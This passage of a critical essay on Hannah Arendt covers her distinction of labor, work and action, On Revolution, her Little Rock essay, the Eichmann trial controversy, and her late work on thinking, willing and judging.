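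Labor meets the body's recurring needs and corresponds to the condition of life itself. Work makes lasting things and corresponds to what she called worldliness, the human need for an artificial world that existed before us and will outlast us. Action means beginning something new among other people through word and deed. It corresponds to plurality, the fact that many different people, not one kind of "Man", share the world.

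Arendt used bread and tables as examples, and a small town offers others. The baker's bread lasts about a day, and then he has to bake again. Whoever sweeps the town hall also has to repeat the job, because the dirt comes back. Arendt remarked that only the mythical stable Hercules cleaned stays clean. The carpenter who makes a table for the hall, however, finishes the job. He pictures the table before he starts, and he can break it up if he dislikes it. Otherwise, his grandchildren may sit at it.

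Now a woman stands up at that table during a town meeting and proposes that the town stop paying a tax it never agreed to. Her speech feeds nobody and leaves no object behind. It is real only because her neighbors hear it, and it will vanish when they die unless the clerk does the small piece of work of writing it down. But it shows them who she is. They already knew what she was, perhaps a widow and a good farmer, but that description would fit other people too.

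Arendt ranked action above labor and work, but she did not despise them. Action depends on both, since labor keeps people alive and work builds the places where they meet and speak. She said that people can live without laboring, as slaveholders do, and without making anything useful, and that such a life is still human, though it may be unjust. She thought a life without speech and action was no longer human, because it is not lived among other people.

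### Natality, promising and forgiving

Arendt now made natality the basis of action, arguing that people can begin something unforeseen because each was once a newcomer. She described speaking and acting as a second birth, in which we take responsibility for the first. She also suggested that natality, rather than mortality, may be the central idea of political thought. In her introduction to the 1998 edition, Margaret Canovan contrasts this with Heidegger, who had put the prospect of one's own death at the center of human existence. Arendt still worked much as he had taught her but reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

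Action is free because people can begin something new, and this also makes it risky. A woman who makes a proposal at a town meeting cannot know what will follow. Her neighbors may back her or denounce her, other towns may copy them, and the governor may send soldiers. Everyone the proposal reaches can also begin something, so its consequences have no natural end. She cannot undo what she has started, whereas a carpenter can take apart a table he has made. Philosophers had often concluded from this that a wise person stays out of public affairs. Arendt argued that they were assuming freedom means complete control, which nobody who lives among other people has.

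Arendt found two partial remedies within action. Promises make the future a little less uncertain. If ten towns pledge to stand together, each can count on the others, but only for what they promised. She compared promises to islands in an ocean of uncertainty, and warned that if people try to map out the whole future by agreement, their promises will no longer bind anyone. Forgiveness deals with the past by releasing people from consequences they did not intend, so that one mistake does not determine the rest of their lives. It is a new and unexpected act, unlike revenge, which is predictable and continues the chain of reactions.

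Arendt credited Jesus of Nazareth with discovering the role of forgiveness in human affairs, and insisted that the discovery holds for people without religious belief. She argued that people cannot forgive themselves and that forgiveness does not extend to deliberate, extreme crimes. She wrote that people cannot forgive what they cannot punish, and she still used Kant's phrase "radical evil" for offenses that could be neither punished nor forgiven. She saw no similar remedy for the processes scientists start in nature. Nuclear physicists were starting processes as unpredictable as any political act, but pacts and forgiveness work only between people.

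### The social and the victory of the laborer

In the last, historical part of the argument, Arendt says that the Greeks confined the tasks of staying alive to the household, whose head ruled it like a despot. Because their households provided for their needs, these heads could meet in the city as equals. "The social" is her term for the modern sphere in which economic and household needs take over public life. A nation then resembles one enormous family with a single interest, and government becomes a sort of housekeeping.

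She said that members of such a society behave but seldom act. She thought economics could become a science only when people had become uniform enough for statistics to describe them, and that the larger the population, the better the statistics would fit. She called bureaucracy, the typical government of such a society, rule by nobody, and thought it could be among the most tyrannical forms of government because no one can be held responsible.

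Arendt traced the change partly to the Reformation, when the seizure of church and peasant land turned people with a fixed place in the world into day laborers, and turned stable property into capital. Locke then treated labor as the source of property, Adam Smith as the source of wealth, and Marx as what defines human beings. Christianity had already taught that life is sacred. When people lost confidence in an afterlife, she argued, they kept the belief that life is the highest good but applied it to the survival and comfort of the species. As the laborer's values prevailed, people came to use up houses, furniture and cars almost as if they were bread, and even presidents and prime ministers thought of their offices as jobs.

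This is the background to her argument about automation in the prologue to *The Human Condition*. She expected machines to empty the factories within a few decades and free mankind from labor, its oldest burden. A privileged few had always had this freedom and had used it for politics or philosophy. Modern people would gain it just when they no longer knew of any higher activity that made it worth having. She thought nothing could be worse than this prospect of "a society of laborers without labor".

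Marx had hoped that spare time would free people's energy for better things, as it had for citizens in Athens. Arendt replied that laborers spend their spare time consuming, and that more of it only makes them greedier. She was also unimpressed by the gains in leisure so far, because they followed a century of inhumanly hard work, and she cited an estimate that the Middle Ages had 141 official holidays a year. She worried most that production would become so fast and effortless that the world of durable things would give way to a stream of goods soon thrown away. Engineers were already choosing the shapes of products to suit the machine.

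Arendt's forecast about factories was half right. Manufacturing's share of employment in rich countries fell a long way, but most people found other jobs, so laborers were not left without labor. Her claim about leisure is harder to accept. She offered no evidence that working people only consume in their free time, and amateur choirs and union meetings are evidence that they do other things. Her argument about what people admire is better. If a society respects only those who earn a living, people who lose their jobs lose respect as well as income, and replacing the income will not restore the respect.

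Arendt also commented briefly on computers. She distinguished between thought, which has no aim outside itself, the pursuit of knowledge, which stops when it reaches its result, and logical reasoning. She regarded logical reasoning as brain power, which is comparable to a laborer's muscle power and can be measured by tests. If human beings were merely animals with superior brain power, she wrote, the new electronic machines would be little humans. She thought the giant computers proved only that Hobbes had been wrong to consider "reckoning with consequences" the highest human ability. This assumes that some thinking is not reckoning, and in 1958 she asserted that more than she argued for it.

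Arendt called thinking perhaps the purest human activity, but she deliberately left it out of *The Human Condition*. She returns to it only on the final page, where she quotes Cato's saying that a man is never more active than when he does nothing. This is an odd ending for a book written against the philosophers' preference for contemplation, and it suggests that she had not said goodbye to philosophy as firmly as she later told Gaus.

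### On Revolution and the councils

In October 1956, while Arendt was turning her lectures into a book, Hungarians revolted against their Soviet-backed government. Within days they had set up councils in factories, neighborhoods and universities, with no party directing them. Soviet troops crushed the revolt in November. Arendt saw the uprising as proof that people could still act, even under a regime she had described as trying to abolish spontaneity. She built the last chapter of *On Revolution* (1963) around such councils.

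*On Revolution* compares the American and French revolutions. Arendt separated liberation, getting rid of an oppressor, from freedom, having a place where citizens can take part in public affairs. Many revolutions achieve liberation. She thought the American Revolution came closest to freedom because the colonists had long practice in governing themselves through townships and assemblies, and in making compacts that bound them to each other by mutual promises. They already had power of their own when they broke with the king, so they could write a constitution that organized this power and set its parts against one another.

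In France, the revolutionaries faced the hungry crowds of Paris. Robespierre and his allies gave up founding a republic to pursue the happiness of the people, and Arendt thought this ruined them. The hungry needed relief too urgently to wait for debate. The leaders saw millions of sufferers as a single mass, and their limitless pity made legal safeguards seem cold. Because nobody can prove that his heart is pure, they suspected one another of hypocrisy and killed one another on that suspicion. Arendt concluded that no revolution had ever solved poverty by political means, and that attempts to do so had led to terror.

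Arendt admitted that America had not been free of misery. By her figures, about 400,000 Black people, nearly all of them enslaved, lived alongside 1,850,000 whites in the colonies in the mid-eighteenth century, and the founders were able to overlook them. This weakens her argument more than she allowed. If the Americans escaped the "social question" because the poorest people in the country were enslaved and out of sight, their success is weak evidence that politics goes better without it. The founders were also concerned about money. A revolt of indebted farmers in Massachusetts helped to bring about the Constitutional Convention, and Madison thought that unequal property was the most common cause of faction. In her account of the French Revolution, Arendt gave little weight to foreign invasion and civil war, which did much to bring on the Terror.

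Arendt criticized the American founders for establishing freedom but failing to provide for its exercise. The Constitution gave representatives a place to debate but left other citizens with only a vote every few years. Jefferson saw the problem late in life and proposed dividing the counties into wards small enough for every citizen to take part. Arendt noticed that similar councils had formed, independently of Jefferson's proposal, in the Paris Commune of 1871, in Russia in 1905 and 1917, in Germany in 1918 and in Hungary. Each time, a revolutionary party or an army destroyed them.

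Arendt tentatively proposed a government made of such councils. Anyone who cared about public affairs could join a local council, which would send a deputy it trusted to the next level, and so on upward. People who didn't care could stay at home, which she counted as a freedom in itself. She accepted that this might mean the end of general suffrage. That is a large concession, since people with the least time for meetings would also lose their vote. None of the councils she drew on lasted long enough to show that the system can govern a country. She attributed their failure partly to their attempts to manage factories, which she considered a job for administrators.

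### Can the social and the political be kept apart?

That explanation depends on the distinction that has drawn more criticism than anything else in her political theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the main objections, many of them from the political theorists Hanna Pitkin and Seyla Benhabib and the philosopher Richard Bernstein. Benhabib and Bernstein object that Arendt ties the social both to bare biological need and to the enormous growth of the modern economy, although an economy that only kept people alive would not grow. Arendt had a reply of sorts. She wrote that labor used to move in a circle, and that once it left the household the circle became a line, an "unnatural growth of the natural". But this only describes the growth, and it leaves out the investors and employers who produced it.

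Bernstein and Pitkin argue that Arendt overlooked power when she compared the economy to a household. The comparison made the economy look like a set of technical problems, when it is also an arrangement in which some people give orders and take most of the proceeds. She should have seen this, because she knew that the Greek household was a despotism. Pitkin, who titled her book on the subject *The Attack of the Blob*, was struck that Arendt spent her life insisting that people can act, yet described the social as a monster from outside that swallows them.

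Bernstein's strongest point is that people often disagree over whether a question is social or political, and that this disagreement is itself political. Employers once said that the length of the working day was a private matter between them and their workers, and husbands said much the same about how they treated their wives. The tax in the town meeting is also both social and political, because it concerns money and who has the right to decide.

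At a conference on Arendt's work in Toronto in 1972, her friend the novelist Mary McCarthy raised this objection with her in person, asking what was left to do in public once war and speeches were over and social questions were excluded. Arendt answered that most questions have two faces, and gave housing as an example. She said that whether everyone should have a decent place to live should not be debated, and that experts can work out how many apartments that takes, but that whether the housing should be racially integrated is a political question.

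This is probably the best defense of the distinction. On this reading, the distinction separates ways of handling a question rather than topics, and it warns against two real mistakes, letting experts settle what citizens should argue about and voting on matters of arithmetic. It also fits her view of the European labor movement, which she admired for seeking a new form of government but found uninteresting when it fought for wages. But people disagree about what counts as decent housing and who should pay for it, and no expert can settle that for them. This version of the distinction is also gentler than the one she had applied to American schools in the 1950s.

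### "Reflections on Little Rock"

In September 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could enter a white high school. Arendt wrote an article about it for *Commentary*, but the editors hesitated so long that she withdrew it. *Dissent* printed the article, "Reflections on Little Rock", in 1959, with two replies and a note in which the editors stated their disagreement with her.

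Arendt opposed segregation laws and wanted the courts to strike them down. But she argued that equality belongs to politics, whereas in society people choose their company and may discriminate. In her view, a holiday resort could admit only Jews or only gentiles, but buses, and hotels in business districts, could not discriminate, because everyone needs them to go about their lives. She placed schools mainly in the social sphere. She thought the government could require children to learn but could not tell parents whom their children had to learn with. If the federal government wanted to defend equality, she argued, it should begin with the laws against interracial marriage, which denied a far more basic right.

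She was ahead of most liberals of the time on marriage, and the Supreme Court struck down the laws against interracial marriage in 1967. But her categories misled her about schools. Southern states ran the schools with public money and had segregated them by law to keep Black citizens in their place, so the matter was political by her own standards. She had also written, with some anger, that adults were asking children to fight their battles. Her thinking had begun with a newspaper photograph of a Black girl walking away from a school with a jeering white mob behind her. She asked what she would do as a Black mother, and answered that she would never send her child where it was not wanted. Her answer reflected her upbringing among assimilated German Jews and her belief that people lost their self-respect by pushing into unwilling company.

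In an interview with Robert Penn Warren published in 1965, the novelist Ralph Ellison said that Arendt had no idea what went on in the minds of Black parents who sent their children through those hostile crowds. The parents knew how dangerous it was, but they also knew that a Black child in the South would have to live with such terror in any case, and had to learn to face it and master both fear and anger. Ellison saw in this a rite of initiation and an ideal of sacrifice, rather than social climbing by parents who used their children as instruments.

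Arendt wrote to Ellison that summer that he was right. She told him that she had not understood the "ideal of sacrifice", and so had misjudged the bodily fear in the situation and the violence behind it. She had written a book on the courage it takes to appear in public, but had failed to recognize that courage in a schoolgirl. Her letter was private, and she never published a retraction. She also did not tell Ellison that the line between the social and the political was in the wrong place.

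## The Eichmann trial, university teaching and The Life of the Mind, 1961–1975

In May 1960 Israeli agents kidnapped Adolf Eichmann in Argentina and flew him to Jerusalem to stand trial. Arendt offered to cover the trial for *The New Yorker*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she wanted to know what someone who had done radical evil looked like. Her five articles came out in February and March 1963, and the book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* followed that spring.

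### The man in the dock

Arendt saw fairly little of Eichmann. She spent several weeks in Jerusalem in April and May 1961, during the prosecution's case, and came back briefly in June. By the historian David Cesarani's count, she heard Eichmann testify on four days at most, and she missed the cross-examination in July. She relied mainly on documents. She later said that she had read the 3,600 pages of his police interrogation very carefully and had often laughed out loud. The Library of Congress has her extensive but incomplete copies of the trial transcripts in English and German. For the history of the deportations she drew heavily on Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961). These sources were a reasonable basis for a book about the case but a weaker one for a book about Eichmann's character, because he was on trial for his life and had every reason to choose his words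 carefully.

Arendt found Eichmann ridiculous. He spoke in stock phrases and official jargon, and boasted of crimes he had lacked the authority to commit, though this hurt his defense. He told his police interrogator, a Jew from Germany, at length why he had never reached a higher rank in the SS, and seemed to expect sympathy. On the gallows he declared that he did not believe in life after death, then told the witnesses that they would all meet again soon. Arendt introduced the phrase "the banality of evil" after describing this scene in *Eichmann in Jerusalem*.

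Arendt thought Eichmann's main defect was thoughtlessness, by which she meant his inability to see anything from another person's point of view. He was neither mad nor stupid in the usual sense. He told the court that he had tried to live by Kant's moral law, and gave a roughly correct definition of it. Arendt pointed out that Kant makes each person a legislator, whereas Eichmann had given that role to Hitler. She never claimed that he merely followed orders. In Hungary in 1944, when his superior Heinrich Himmler wanted to stop the deportations, Eichmann did what he could to continue them.

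### The Jewish councils

About a dozen pages on the Jewish councils caused most of the anger at the book. The Nazis had set up these councils in the communities they controlled, and many compiled lists of residents and property and helped organize the transports. Arendt wrote that if the Jews had had no leaders or organizations, there would have been chaos and misery, but the number of dead would hardly have been between four and a half and six million. One of her examples was the Netherlands, where about 10,000 of the 20,000 to 25,000 Jews who went into hiding survived, while only 519 of some 103,000 deported came back from the death camps.

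According to her figures, hiding was much safer than obeying. But half of the Jews would not necessarily have survived if everyone had hidden, because people who hid needed money, non-Jewish friends and a place to go, and there were not enough places. Her critics made a similar point when she suggested that the Jews should have gone underground. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units shot more than a million Jews, usually without needing a council's help. Arendt also treated the councils too much alike. Isaiah Trunk's history *Judenrat* (1972) later described in detail how differently they behaved, and under what threats.

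Many readers thought she was blaming the Jews for not resisting. But when the prosecutor asked survivors why they had not resisted, she had called the question cruel and silly. She told Gaus that the controversy had raised only one serious question, whether a person may keep silent about something true because it could do harm, and that only she had asked it. She thought the book had damaged no legitimate interest, but conceded that people could disagree about what is legitimate. She lost several friends over the book. *Dear Hannah Arendt* contains her correspondence with the historian Leni Yahil, with whom she had become close in Jerusalem in 1961. Their letters stopped when the articles appeared, and Yahil tried and failed to revive the correspondence eight years later.

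### Why Eichmann had to hang

The court convicted Eichmann of crimes against the Jewish people and against humanity, and Israel hanged him in 1962. Arendt agreed with the sentence, though she disliked Prime Minister Ben-Gurion's wish to use the trial as a lesson in Jewish suffering. She admired the judges but thought they had not fully understood the crime. In her view, genocide is an attack on human diversity, in this case committed on the Jewish people, and so it concerns all mankind. She would have preferred an international court.

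Arendt's portrait of Eichmann also created a legal difficulty. Criminal law normally assumes that an offender meant to do wrong, and she doubted that he had known he was doing wrong. She therefore wrote her own verdict, addressed to him. She granted that he might have become a willing tool of mass murder only through bad luck, but argued that he had still carried out the policy, and that in politics obeying a policy means supporting it. He and his superiors had acted as though they could decide who should inhabit the earth. She wrote that nobody could therefore be expected to want to share the earth with him, and that this was the only reason he must hang.

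Arendt had called plurality the condition of politics, and she now used it to justify an execution. Her argument is striking but not clearly better than the court's. She condemned Eichmann for deciding who may live on the earth, but she made the same kind of decision about him. The two decisions differ because Eichmann had helped to kill millions of people, which is the ordinary reason for punishing him.

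### Scholem's letter

Gershom Scholem wrote to Arendt on 23 June 1963. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books, he first conceded some of what she had said about the Jewish role. He then accused her of lacking *ahavath Yisrael*, love of the Jewish people. She readily agreed, according to The Forward's *Pen Pals Reunited*. She answered that she had never loved any people or collective, only her friends, and that being Jewish was simply a fact of her life. Scholem insisted on publishing the letters, although, according to La Vie des idées (2013), Arendt had not wanted to take part in the controversy. The magazine *Encounter* published the exchange under the title of her book, *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (Scholem and Arendt, 1964), and their friendship did not recover.

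Scholem also complained that "the banality of evil" was a slogan, and much less impressive than her earlier analysis of radical evil. Arendt replied that she had changed her mind. She now thought that evil was never radical, only extreme, and that it could lay waste to the whole world because it spreads "like a fungus on the surface". She wrote that anyone who tries to think about evil looks for its roots and finds none, and that only good has depth.

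The change in her view was smaller than it sounds. In 1951 she had already found that no ordinary motive could explain the camps, but she took this as a sign of something too deep to understand. After Jerusalem she thought that, in Eichmann's case at least, the lack of such a motive hid nothing deeper. She still considered the crimes monstrous, and used the word "banal" to describe the man who had committed them.

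### What Eichmann said in Argentina

Later evidence casts doubt on Arendt's view of Eichmann. In 1957 Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist who had served in the Waffen-SS, recorded long conversations with Eichmann in Buenos Aires. For *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011, in English 2014), the German philosopher Bettina Stangneth pieced together the surviving tapes, the transcripts and Eichmann's own manuscripts from several archives. Among old comrades, Eichmann was proud of his work. He said he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews whom a Nazi statistician had counted. He also wrote at length to justify the killing as part of a struggle between peoples. Stangneth concludes that Eichmann was playing a role when he appeared as a dull official in the Jerusalem courtroom, and that he fooled Arendt, among others.

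Arendt could not have read most of this material. *Life* magazine had printed extracts in 1960, but the court admitted only a small part of the transcripts. Stangneth thinks the evidence at the trial should have been enough. Eichmann may have been performing in Buenos Aires too, since his listeners wanted to hear a proud Nazi, and Arendt had noticed how much he bragged. But he gained little there by sounding like a fanatic, and he had more reason to pretend in Jerusalem, where his life might depend on sounding like a clerk. His conduct in Hungary also fits better with how he presented himself in Argentina.

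Arendt's defenders reply that thoughtlessness is compatible with ideological conviction. In "Ideology and Terror" she had described an ideology as a chain of deductions that experience cannot interrupt. A man can follow such a chain with great energy, and write hundreds of pages about it, without considering how it looks to his victims. They therefore read the Argentine papers as evidence that Eichmann was both fanatical and thoughtless.

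The reply that Eichmann's convictions were themselves thoughtless defends Arendt's concept but not her account of him. She wrote in 1971 that his deeds could not be traced to any "ideological conviction", and in *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she denied that he was a fanatical antisemite. The reply also makes her concept less useful, because if both a careerist and a fanatic can be thoughtless, the word no longer distinguishes them. Her general claim, that someone can take part in enormous crimes without deep wickedness, may well be true of many people who worked under Eichmann, but he was a poor example of it.

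### Chicago, the New School and the Kant course

In 1963 Arendt joined the Committee on Social Thought, a small interdisciplinary graduate program at the University of Chicago. The Library of Congress lists her there as "professor and visiting lecturer" until 1975, while other accounts give 1967 as the end of her appointment. The double title probably explains the difference, since she moved in 1967 to the New School for Social Research in New York, where she taught until her death.

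Arendt told Gaus in October 1964 that her profession was political theory, and that she avoided the expression "political philosophy" because tradition had burdened it too heavily. She also told him that she cared about the process of thinking itself and was not interested in the effect of her work while she was writing it, which is how one might expect a philosopher to talk. Three years later, the New School appointed her university professor of philosophy.

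Arendt lectured on Kant's political philosophy at Chicago in 1964 and on moral philosophy at Chicago and the New School in 1965 and 1966. In the fall of 1970 she gave a revised Kant course at the New School. In these lectures, published as *Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy* (Arendt, 1982), she told her students that Kant had never written a political philosophy. She called his *Doctrine of Right*, which deals with property and the state, "rather boring and pedantic". She looked for his political thought in the *Critique of Judgment*, mostly in what he said about taste.

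Kant distinguished two ways of judging. Often we apply a rule we already have, as when a clerk decides whether a form is complete. But when someone calls a rose beautiful, no rule proves it, yet he expects other people to agree. Kant thought he can reasonably expect this only if he has set aside his private interest and compared his response with those other people might have. Kant called this an "enlarged mentality". Arendt thought we judge political events the same way, because they are new and no rule quite fits them.

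Examples can guide judgment in some ways that rules cannot. In a seminar she held alongside the lectures, Arendt said that a Greek who called a man courageous would have had Achilles at the back of his mind. The example has to be well chosen, and it works only for people who know it, so "Bonapartism" means something only to those who share the memory of Napoleon.

Most scholars think Arendt misread Kant, according to De Gruyter's *Hannah Arendt's Lectures on Kant's Political Philosophy*. Kant clearly did write a political philosophy, even if she found it dull. Her account of judgment does not depend on Kant having held it. Its more serious gap is that two people can both consider everyone's standpoint and still disagree, and she offered no way to decide between them.

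Arendt also kept writing about current politics, and *Crises of the Republic* (1972) collects her essays on the Pentagon Papers, civil disobedience and violence. In the essay on violence she argued that power and violence are opposites, although people tend to treat violence as the strongest form of power. Power arises when people act together, and it lasts only as long as they stay together. Violence depends on weapons, so a few people can use it against many. A governor can use soldiers to break up a town meeting and make everyone obey, but the soldiers cannot give him the support the meeting had. She concluded that governments tend to turn to violence when they are losing power, and that violence can destroy power but never create it. The second claim is probably too strong, because some regimes that began by force later won support.

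### Can thinking prevent evil?

The Eichmann case left Arendt with a question that political theory could not answer. If a man had done evil because he did not think, would thinking have stopped him? By thinking she meant the habit of examining whatever happens, regardless of the results, and she asked whether the habit itself might help keep people from doing wrong. She did not mean intelligence or education, since plenty of educated Germans had cooperated.

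She approached it by looking at the few Germans who had refused to take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in "Personal Responsibility under Dictatorship" (1964) that these people had asked whether they could go on living with themselves after doing certain things, since a person cannot leave himself as he can leave someone he disagrees with. She did not think they had firmer moral rules than others, because many respectable citizens had rules and exchanged them for new ones when the regime changed.

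An invitation to give the Gifford Lectures at the University of Aberdeen gave her a reason to work this out at length. She was the first woman to give them. She lectured on thinking in 1973, but a heart attack interrupted the second series, on willing, in May 1974. The lectures became *The Life of the Mind*. McCarthy (1976), in *Saying Good-bye to Hannah*, recalled that Arendt thought of it as her last book and the companion to *The Human Condition*. It was to have parts on thinking, willing and judging, to match labor, work and action in the earlier book.

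### Thinking

Arendt returned to the distinction between thinking and knowing that she had drawn in *The Human Condition*. Using terms from Kant, she now wrote that knowing aims at truth and thinking looks for meaning. Suppose a town clerk in an occupied country receives an order to list the Jewish residents. He can find out how many there are and where they live, but gathering more information will not settle what it means to draw up such a list.

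Arendt took from Socrates the idea that thinking is a silent conversation in which one person is two, asking and answering. A clerk ordered to draw up a list that will help to murder his neighbors has to stop working to think about it. If he tells himself that it is only a list, he then has to reply to that. He becomes one person again when the conversation ends, but he knows he will have to face his partner later, and if he helps with the murders, he will have to live with a murderer. Conscience, in Arendt's account, is a by-product of this conversation and tells him only what he cannot do. Thinking also loosens the hold of accepted rules, so he has to judge the order for himself.

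Arendt claimed little for thinking in ordinary times. She argued that people who think become conspicuous only when everyone else is swept along, because their refusal to join in is then a kind of action.

Heidegger, whom Arendt knew well, was the hardest case for this theory, because he had spent his life thinking and still joined the Nazi Party. In her tribute for his eightieth birthday, she treated this as an error to which philosophers are prone because they are not at home in human affairs. But if so, withdrawing from the world to think can make a person's judgment worse. She had also admitted that some of Socrates' companions turned out badly. And a murderer may get on well with himself, as Eichmann apparently did in Buenos Aires. Arendt could answer that such a man has never really held the conversation with himself that she called thinking, but this answer is circular unless there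 is evidence for it other than his crimes. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that thinking sometimes gives people a reason to refuse to take part in wrongdoing.

### Willing

The clerk may know that he could not live with himself if he drew up the list, and still draw it up. Arendt therefore turned to the will, which she defined as the power to begin. The will either interrupts the chain of motives and causes or is an illusion. In her account, the ancient Greeks had no notion of the will. Saint Paul discovered it when he found that he did not do the good he wanted to do, and Augustine described a will that commands itself and meets its own resistance. The medieval theologian Duns Scotus went furthest, holding that the will can refuse even what reason shows to be best, and that a person who chooses could at the same moment have chosen otherwise.

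Arendt thought that most philosophers had disliked this freedom because a free act is one that might not have happened, and they preferred what is necessary. Men of action had avoided it too. When the American founders started something new, they looked to ancient Rome for a precedent. She ended the volume with natality, as she had done before, but this time it did not satisfy her. Augustine's idea, she wrote, seems to tell us only that we are "doomed to be free by virtue of being born", whether we like it or not. She called this an impasse that only the faculty of judgment could resolve.

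### The unwritten part on judging

Arendt finished the draft on willing on a Saturday. She died the following Thursday, 4 December 1975, at a dinner with Salo Baron, her old colleague from the Jewish organizations. A sheet in her typewriter had the heading "Judging" and two epigraphs. One was a Latin line, "The victorious cause pleased the gods, but the defeated one pleases Cato". The other came from Goethe's *Faust*, where Faust wishes he could give up magic and stand before nature as a man alone. McCarthy wrote a few weeks later that Arendt had sketched the part on judging and written some of it, which can be true only if her lecture notes count.

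The line about Cato suggests the direction of her argument. She had used it to end the volume on thinking, where she credited it to the elder Cato, though the poet Lucan wrote it about the younger Cato. Hegel had left the final verdict on events to history, and so to whoever won. Arendt wanted historians and other spectators to keep the right to say that the losing side had been better.

McCarthy, Arendt's literary executor, edited the two finished parts, which came out in 1977 and 1978, and added extracts from the Kant lectures as an appendix. She had corrected Arendt's English for years, but this time Arendt was not alive to object. *De-Centering Arendt* (Schmidt 2020) finds large differences between the published text and the manuscript in tone, vocabulary and sentence structure, and sometimes in content. McCarthy smoothed out the typescript's repeated stops and restarts. Wallstein Verlag's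 edition of *The Life of the Mind*, part of a critical edition of Arendt's works, prints the typescript for the first time, so readers can now compare the two versions.

When the volumes of *The Life of the Mind* appeared, a reviewer in *The New York Review of Books* found them a collection of loosely related themes without sustained inquiry. He also objected that Arendt called judging the most political mental ability but then assigned it to spectators instead of citizens.

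Ronald Beiner, then a graduate student, read the Kant lectures in the Library of Congress and proposed publishing them in full. McCarthy resisted at first, and Arendt's publisher, William Jovanovich, thought the lectures were too unpolished, as De Gruyter recounts. They came out in 1982 with a long essay by Beiner. He had good reasons for thinking the lectures a fair guide to the missing part, since the plan for "Judging" at the end of the first volume closely matches their order, and Arendt had copied some passages from them into that volume almost word for word.

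Beiner also argued that Arendt had two theories of judgment. In the 1960s, he wrote, she described how citizens judge when deciding what to do together; from about 1970, she described a solitary spectator looking back on what others have done. This is the most disputed part of his reconstruction, because it implies that she ended by moving judgment out of politics. *Judging in Arendt's Kant Lectures* (2024) holds that judgment was part of her political thinking from early on. In an article summarized in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Origin and Character of Hannah Arendt's Theory of Judgment* (2012), David Marshall traces the theory to notebooks she kept between 1952 and 1957. In her Kant lectures, Arendt says that actor and spectator become united when both are guided by the idea of mankind. Beiner's two phases therefore look more like a change of emphasis than two separate theories.

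A simpler reason for caution is that the lectures date from 1970, five years before Arendt finished the volume on willing. She is unlikely to have already said in notes for a class what she meant to say about the impasse at the end of that volume. Beiner called his essay a "speculative reconstruction", which seems about right.
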